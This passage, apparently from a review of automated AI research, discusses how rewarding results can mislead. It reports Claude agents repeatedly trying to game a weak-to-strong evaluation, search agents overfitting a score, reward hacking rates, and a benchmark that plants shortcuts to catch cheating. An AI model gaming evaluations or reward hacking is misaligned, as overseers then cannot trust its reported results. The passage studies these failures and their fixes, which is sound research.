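Even a fast and accurate result doesn't measure importance. People chose both of the problems in the automated laboratory, just as they chose Bailey and colleagues' target theorems. Immediate results also undervalue groundwork. *REI* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, says that changing the formula a system minimises can raise its score at once, while modelling each user's several interests may help less at first and more after further work. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated on a few dominant types of method.

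Rewarding success can also penalise important failures. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Their result became important evidence against the ether, but a system rewarded for detecting that motion would have earned nothing.

### When the result becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to experimental results too, once a system selects or trains on them. While building the text-prediction problem, Si and colleagues found several times that an idea had changed the model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This lowered the loss without making the model any better at prediction. They added a final test that revealed one word at a time, which prevented this.

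A method that scores well in an experiment can also fail in practical use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* defines the score as the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that the training recovers. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine agents came close to a perfect score in five days and far outperformed human researchers, but they also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The method may have worked only in the original setting, so this failure doesn't prove that the winning score came from gaming.

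Repeated attempts can also inflate a lead in a comparison. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap on ten problems and outscored 28 human safety researchers. But it made more than 150 attempts on the deception problem alone, while the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed agents that repeatedly edited a training program and kept the edits that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, the agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the agents' gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests. Some of this difference would be expected without gaming, because the separate tests covered related but different tasks, to which even a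 real improvement might not fully carry over.

Their repair steers the agent towards neglected kinds of change and rejects near-copies of recent ones. Every ten rounds, it compares the agent's score with an audit score and undoes recent work if the gap has grown too wide. Because the audit score influences the search, He and colleagues kept a further set of tests that no part of the system could read. The share of the gain that carried over to these tests was 84% higher than with the unrepaired system.

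*BAITBENCH* (2026) uses a similar comparison to catch cheating. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and checks whether an agent's public score exceeds its score on hidden data.

Selecting on results does not always encourage gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own software, and whose versions were selected by a numeric grade. On a separate set of programming tasks, their rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The experiment did not identify which rewrites caused the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the official submissions of the best models, and attribute this partly to prompts and tasks designed to prevent it.

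Hidden tests offer no protection if the measure is wrong. Yang and Shi originally asked their panel only for the probability that a change would help more under a certain condition. They treated the rest as the probability that it would help less, although the condition might also make no difference. If a model considered "more" 20% likely, "less" 10% and "no difference" 70%, the measure treated "less" as 80% likely, so a true claim of "less" looked expected. No true claim of "less" could count as surprising, although such claims made up more than half of all true claims.

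When generators saw some experimental results before proposing claims, they tended to propose claims of "more" more often, and their surprise scores rose. Three preregistered stages of testing supported this apparent benefit. An outside audit then traced the problem to the question the panel had been asked. When Yang and Shi asked the same panel about all three outcomes, its estimates no longer showed a clear benefit for the Claude generators.
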